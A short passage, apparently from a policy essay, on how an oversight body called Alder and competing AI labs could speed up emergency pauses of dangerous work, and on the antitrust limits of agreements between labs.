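Starting with the mildest measure can also waste time. If Alder gave a request, a formal warning and a joint review a week each, it would need three weeks to reach a pause. It should skip any step that cannot work in time to prevent irreversible damage, and explain why afterwards. A published list of triggers cannot cover every danger, so the labs might allow a three-day hold for an unlisted danger but require a listed trigger for any longer hold.

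None of these shortcuts solves the legal problem, because even a three-day hold is an agreement between competitors to stop work. The labs would need advice from the government before an emergency, but a letter from the Justice Department would not stop customers from suing. In the first hours, a lab can safely take only steps that need no agreement: stop its own agents, block an attack on its systems, warn the victims and tell the authorities.
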